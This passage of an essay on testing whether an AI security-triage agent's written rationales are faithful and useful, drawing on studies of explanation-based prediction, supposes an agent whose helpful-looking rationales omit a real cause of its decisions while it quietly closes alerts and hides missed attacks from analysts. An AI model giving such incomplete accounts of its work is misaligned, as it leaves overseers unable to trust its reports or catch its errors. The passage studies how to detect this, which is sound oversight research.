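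This is a good way to judge a rationale used as advice, since an analyst can check the agent's reasons whether or not they caused the escalation. It also doesn't rely on ratings, which matters because people often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

Yet a useful rationale can omit an important cause of the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent's remarks about foreign sign-ins help analysts confirm attacks twice as fast. The rationales would do very well in such an experiment, even while the agent kept closing alerts about ordinary accounts without payment rights. Analysts who studied only the escalated alerts would not see the attacks it missed.

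Herrewijnen and colleagues call usefulness a complement to faithfulness and write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." Their proposal therefore still depends on faithfulness, which they consider hard to test. Requiring faithfulness seems too strict for advice that a person can check, but it is reasonable when someone uses the rationale to decide which alerts the agent may handle alone.

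### Applying the test to agents

The evidence that explanations help readers predict what frontier models do comes mainly from single choices between two options, based on short descriptions. Mayne and colleagues also tested written stories about social stereotypes, where NSG was only 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The subject may partly explain these low scores, since NSG was also low on the driving dilemmas. In the tables, explanations of Qwen3-32B's answers helped less as more features changed.

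An agent's run can change much more than that. If the team changes the country in an alert, the agent may open the mailbox record it previously skipped, find the forwarding rule and escalate for a reason that its first rationale couldn't have included. The reader's prediction would be wrong even if that rationale was faithful. The team could give the agent the same tool results in both runs, but then the test would no longer cover how the agent chooses what to investigate.

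Readers could instead predict the agent's next step, such as whether it will open the mailbox record. A 40-step run allows many such predictions, and the team could check each one against the execution log. For verdicts, the team could choose past alerts where one fact appears without another that usually accompanies it, such as a foreign sign-in to an account without payment rights. It should report the results for these alerts separately, because NSG is an average and a few wrong predictions about the most dangerous alerts would barely change it.
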